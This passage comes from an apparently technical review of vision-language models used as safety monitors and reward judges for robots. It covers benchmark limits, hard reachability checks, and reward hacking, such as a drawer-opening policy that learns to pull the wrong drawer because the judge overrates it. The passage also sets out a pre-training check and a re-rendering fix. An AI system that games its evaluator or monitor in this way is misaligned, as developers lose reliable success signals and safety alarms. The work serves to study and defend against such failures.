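The paper found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and that smaller models and shorter reasoning usually lowered accuracy. Models also had trouble keeping to the limits of a specific robot body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises this result by saying that no major model had a constraint violation rate below 30%. Those models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models probably do better. Even then, additional training on reasoning about safety improved the results.

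The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a test of a model that supervises a robot policy. The model should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and call a person when it is unsure. These tasks are closer to what a deployed judge has to do than answering questions about a finished clip.

Hansen and Xu report large gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on following safety instructions and detecting people. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about earlier models, calls the same kind of person detection "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

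### Can a VLM learn the limits?

One strong argument for learning is that many dangers depend on what things are, and nobody can list them all in advance. For example, a robot that slowly hands a toddler a pair of scissors, without touching anyone, passes every check on speed and distance. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that robot safety work has the wrong focus because it prevents collisions, which the post considers a solved problem, but does not safeguard the model's decisions.

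The case for a separate check is that a VLM's verdict can be wrong without warning, and the robot may already be moving. A reachability check, by contrast, rejects a plan before the robot moves if the robot could hit an obstacle. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs

1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.35 m

to stop. With 5 cm added for imprecise steering and braking, the check rejects any path with an obstacle less than 0.40 m ahead. It will therefore refuse a path with an obstacle at 0.38 m, although the robot would probably have stopped in time. It will also approve a path through a glass door that the sensors missed. And as Liang and colleagues note, reachability describes what is feasible, not whether the robot has done its task.

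*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that lets a language model call a robot's abilities as tools. Each tool has a post-condition, a short description of what the world should look like if the action worked. After every manipulation, a separate VLM compares the camera images with the post-condition. This VLM never receives the planner's reasoning or description of the action, so neither can influence its verdict.

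That separation is sensible, but the check is still a learned judgement. On 90 moments from three robots, it was right 93.3% of the time. In all six mistakes, it wrongly judged an action complete, accepting two of 30 failures and four of 30 unfinished actions.

For finishing tasks, this accuracy is enough to help a lot. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the evaluator is right with probability α, and the robot gets up to k attempts, then the chance of a real success is

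p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the chance that the evaluator orders another attempt. With p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and k = 5, p* is about 0.98, so a five-step task succeeds 91% of the time instead of 33%. The formula assumes that the robot can try again after every failure. That holds for a missed grasp but not for a burn or a broken glass, and the post-condition check comes only after the movement, too late to prevent such damage.

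A separate program sets Thea's hard limit. Before the base moves, the program takes fresh distance readings in four directions. It blocks navigation if no direction is clear and shortens any direct movement that would go too far. The language model can't skip or override this check. But the check covers only the base, and Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people as open problems, so the forum post's claim that physical contact is solved is premature.

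In practice, developers combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes adding reasoning about dangers on top of low-level systems such as collision avoidance. *LEASH* (2026) pairs safety gates with a shared safety policy, and reports that this lowered risk for every planner tested without reducing task success.

### Evidence that could replace the separate check

Benchmark scores alone won't justify removing the hard check, because the benchmarks are too small. ASIMOV-2.0 has 287 injury videos, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. If a model judged all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 287, at 95% confidence). A robot that makes one safety decision a minute could then make a mistake about every hour and 40 minutes on average.

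A better test would run the VLM and the reachability check on the same real robot, with dummies in place of people and external sensors recording exact positions. Researchers would stage hundreds of near misses, some defined by a distance, speed or force limit and others that depend on what an object is. They would set both systems to the same false-alarm rate and count the dangers each failed to detect in time for the robot to stop. If the VLM matched the reachability check on the near misses defined by a limit, including in poor light and with unfamiliar objects, the case for a separate check would be much weaker. If the VLM kept missing brief or narrow violations even when given the measured distances, better perception wouldn't be enough, and the limit should stay in a program that the model can't override.

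For generated video, the test is simpler. Researchers could give a world model and a real robot the same actions, then compare how the video and the real run end. A physics judge is useful here if the videos it passes match the real endings more often than the videos it rejects.

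## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on recordings made before any policy was trained on its scores. Training changes what the judge scores, because the policy tries new behaviour and repeats whatever earns a high score. A judge that is accurate on the recordings can therefore still train the policy to do the wrong thing.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's true return and that of the best possible policy. Suppose a judge scores 999 of 1,000 recorded rollouts correctly but gives the remaining one, a failure, a 1 instead of a 0. Its average error is 0.001. If that failure is easier to produce than a success, a policy may learn to repeat it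 and earn perfect scores without doing the task.

### Rising scores without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task with rewards only from a general-purpose VLM. The VLM often reported success too early. The policy's rewards rose during training, but it never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 40 tasks in four sets of simulated environments and on a real robot. Each policy started from random actions and learned only from a judge's scores, with no demonstrations or success signals. Policies reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge's predicted progress was high but true success was low.

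The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, is a VLM with 8 billion parameters that describes what has changed before it scores each moment. It reached the same standard on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. A version trained only on expert videos, some of them partly reversed, was much easier to exploit than the full version, which was also trained on simulated rollouts with random actions inserted. This result supports including bad behaviour in a judge's training data.

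In all these failures, a developer who checked the policy's true success rate would have noticed the problem.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a failure that this check misses. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot performed the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name.

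The policy had learned from demonstrations and then practised for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. Its reward was the success probability that Robometer gave at the end of each attempt. Other copies of the policy trained on RoboReward, on Robometer's published training recipe, or on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the change in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts. Before this training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

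| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five training runs on Robometer. The small rise in wrong-object failures measured by the simulator is well within the margin of error.

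Even the gain in success is less impressive than it looks. Luo and colleagues later added three more runs each for Robometer and the simulator's measurement. Across all eight Robometer runs, the robot also pulled the upper drawer open in about half of the additional successes, compared with about a quarter with the simulator's measurement.

Robometer's recipe didn't help, because it ends an attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

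The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the policies trained in simulation on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the difference is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who tracked only success would have seen Robometer's policies improve.

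### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a judge is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. The policy failed 424 times, and only 72 of these were wrong-object failures. Robometer separated successes from the other 352 failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so the total is

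(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been 0 and the total would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to rescore 3,584 drawer attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so they did depend on the kind of task in the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.747) than those that opened the top one (0.602). RoboReward made the same mistake. Both judges had been trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but this evidently hadn't taught them to tell one drawer from another.

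### Which outcomes become more common

A simple formula explains why success and wrong-object failures rose together. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces rollout τ, π(τ) the probability after training, and r(τ) the judge's score. Training then maximises

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

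The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the mix of rollouts has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total. This requires

r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

to have the same value for every rollout. Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the penalty therefore keeps the old rollouts but reweights each one by exp(r/β).

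The table works this out for the drawer with β = 1. For simplicity, it gives every rollout the average score of its kind. The average of about 0.18 for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Average score r | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| exp(r) | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
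| Share × exp(r) | 0.326 | 0.260 | 0.822 |
| New share | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 1.408. Other failures lose about 10 points, and both successes and wrong-object failures gain. Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average, but wrong-object failures still rose because they only had to score higher than the failures they replaced.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and an outcome's share is multiplied by roughly

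1 + (its average score − the overall average) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the rollouts it competes with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so its score has to exceed the overall average.

Individual attempts fit this account. In five training runs from a different starting policy, 302 of the attempts that had previously failed for reasons other than a wrong object became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures.

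The formula is less reliable for exact amounts. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's rollouts, choosing β to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. This predicted that success would increase by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across the eight runs, the average increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, and reweighting old rollouts cannot predict it.

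When β is small, average scores matter less than which outcome has the highest individual scores. In a simpler experiment, the policy network stayed fixed and training only affected the choice among 24 noise sequences that determined its movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Tracking the success rate would have caught this failure, but not the milder one in the main experiment.

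### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues found the rule after seeing the results, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, so they tested it on a second task. A robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, so applying the rule meant comparing the scores of these two outcomes.

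Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second position. When the decoy was nearly red, the cube's starting position affected the score more than which cube the robot stacked. The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements, then trained three policies on each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average score, decoy stacked | Average score, target stacked | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
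|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the true success signal removed the decoy stacks that had become more common when the policy was trained on Robometer's scores. In the other two, training on Robometer's scores raised task success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes can therefore change whether Robometer is a good reward for training.

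Getting these predictions right required knowing which outcomes competed. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, while the average over all rollouts was 0.34. Comparing the two, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted a rise in decoy stacks. Luo and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had already swapped the cubes and found that the policy chose by position. Other developers would have to study their own starting policy just as closely.

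### A check before training

The rule leads to a practical check:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the rollouts with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label this many videos by hand. On the videos from the physical drawer, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all of that policy's trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

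Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. This is strong evidence for the rule, although it covers only two tasks and comes from the group that proposed the rule. The check also requires someone to name the failure in advance. If the starting policy never knocks over a glass, its rollouts can't show how the judge would score a fallen glass.

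Wan and colleagues propose a different test, which runs during training. The training judge and a panel of judges not used to train the policy each score its first and latest versions. If the training judge's score rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the gain. This should expose faults peculiar to the training judge. It would probably have missed the drawer problem if the panel had consisted of RoboReward, which gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. A useful panel needs a different source of evidence, such as measured drawer positions or a person.

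### Putting the other objects back

If a judge fails the check, training needs a different reward. Stopping training early reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it, since wrong-object failures had already increased at the first checkpoint Luo and colleagues tested. They also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

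Their solution works in a simulator and needs no success labels. After each attempt, a program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and renders the frame again. The same Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show that drawer where it began, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

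On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Policies trained on the new score succeeded more often, by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks fell from 20% to 0% and task success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the retrained drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer, and succeeded about as often.

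Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

The method needs a simulator that can save the whole scene and move individual objects, so it can't be applied to a camera recording of a real attempt. Policies trained this way can still run on a real robot. But a simulator with exact positions could also run a handwritten goal check, and on the drawer the simulator's own measurement worked as well as re-rendering. Re-rendering is most useful when there are too many tasks to write a check for each.

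It also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the new frames show the glass standing. A developer who cares about the glass would need a separate penalty.

### Do better judges still train better policies?

Several results suggest that judges that score recordings well are also useful for training policies. RoboReward reports a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained on it. DriveReward's scores improved driving planners by roughly half to three quarters as much as the exact rule did. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained policies on two unfamiliar simulated tasks with different versions of Robometer. The version trained on comparisons and failures ranked recordings best, and its policies also learned fastest. They needed a quarter to half as much practice as policies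 trained with a success signal alone.

These findings are consistent with the drawer experiment, where Robometer also raised success, because a policy's success rate is little evidence of what it does when it fails. Robometer also doesn't always encourage a policy to move the wrong object. Its developers report that a real robot trained on its scores learned to avoid that mistake, and the same happened in two of the three stacking arrangements. The outcome depends on how the judge scores the mistake compared with the alternatives in the scene.

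Accuracy on recordings is also a poor guide to which judge will train better policies when the judges are of different kinds. On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer's final scores matched the true order of the rollouts much better than SOLE-R1's (0.473 against 0.196). But when Schroeder and colleagues, who developed SOLE-R1, trained policies from scratch with each judge, SOLE-R1 produced far better results. Policies trained with Robometer almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. This doesn't show which judge is better overall, because the tasks differed from the benchmark's and SOLE-R1's own developers ran the comparison. However, a policy that starts with random actions produces many rollouts unlike those in a benchmark of trained robots.

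The drawer experiment did not include the newest general VLMs or a judge with strict rules about objects. D&A has such rules, and training on its scores stopped a robot from picking up an ice cream cone instead of fruit. Better judges may well reduce the problem, but a judge's higher average accuracy doesn't show that it does.

### Uses that put less pressure on a score

Wan and colleagues divide the uses of a judge's score by whether they involve a search for behaviour that scores well. Ranking finished policies and filtering recordings put the least pressure on the judge, because the rollouts were produced without using its score. Training puts the most pressure on it, because training searches for behaviour that scores highly. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend testing selection and filtering before full policy training.

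Robometer has worked well for filtering training data. Its developers used it to pick the 100 clips most relevant to a task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies trained on these clips succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on clips chosen by the best competing method. Robometer also helped in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and so can't discover new errors in the judge through exploration. On two real tasks with a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often, on average, as those trained with the best alternative reward.

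A judge's mistakes can do harm even under low optimization pressure. Suppose a filter kept the 72 wrong-object failures in the original drawer rollouts and removed only the 352 other failures. The wrong-object failures would then make up 45% of the remaining 160 rollouts, up from 14% of the original set. A policy that imitated these rollouts would learn from the wrong drawer almost half the time. But filtering has the advantage of producing a fixed collection, which a person can inspect once to remove the errors.

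Using the judge to choose among a policy's proposed actions falls between filtering and training. Each additional proposal is another chance for the judge to overrate a bad action, but the policy doesn't learn to produce more actions that the judge overrates.

Wan and colleagues also put systems that stop or block a robot during operation in the high-pressure group. In their view, these systems, like training rewards, have to judge behaviour produced by a search for their errors. Errors are also serious because they can damage the hardware. Such a system may use an alarm threshold calibrated on earlier rollouts, as SAFE does. The calibration can hold while the policy stays the same. If the policy then trains against the alarm, its rollouts no longer resemble the earlier ones, and the guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer applies.
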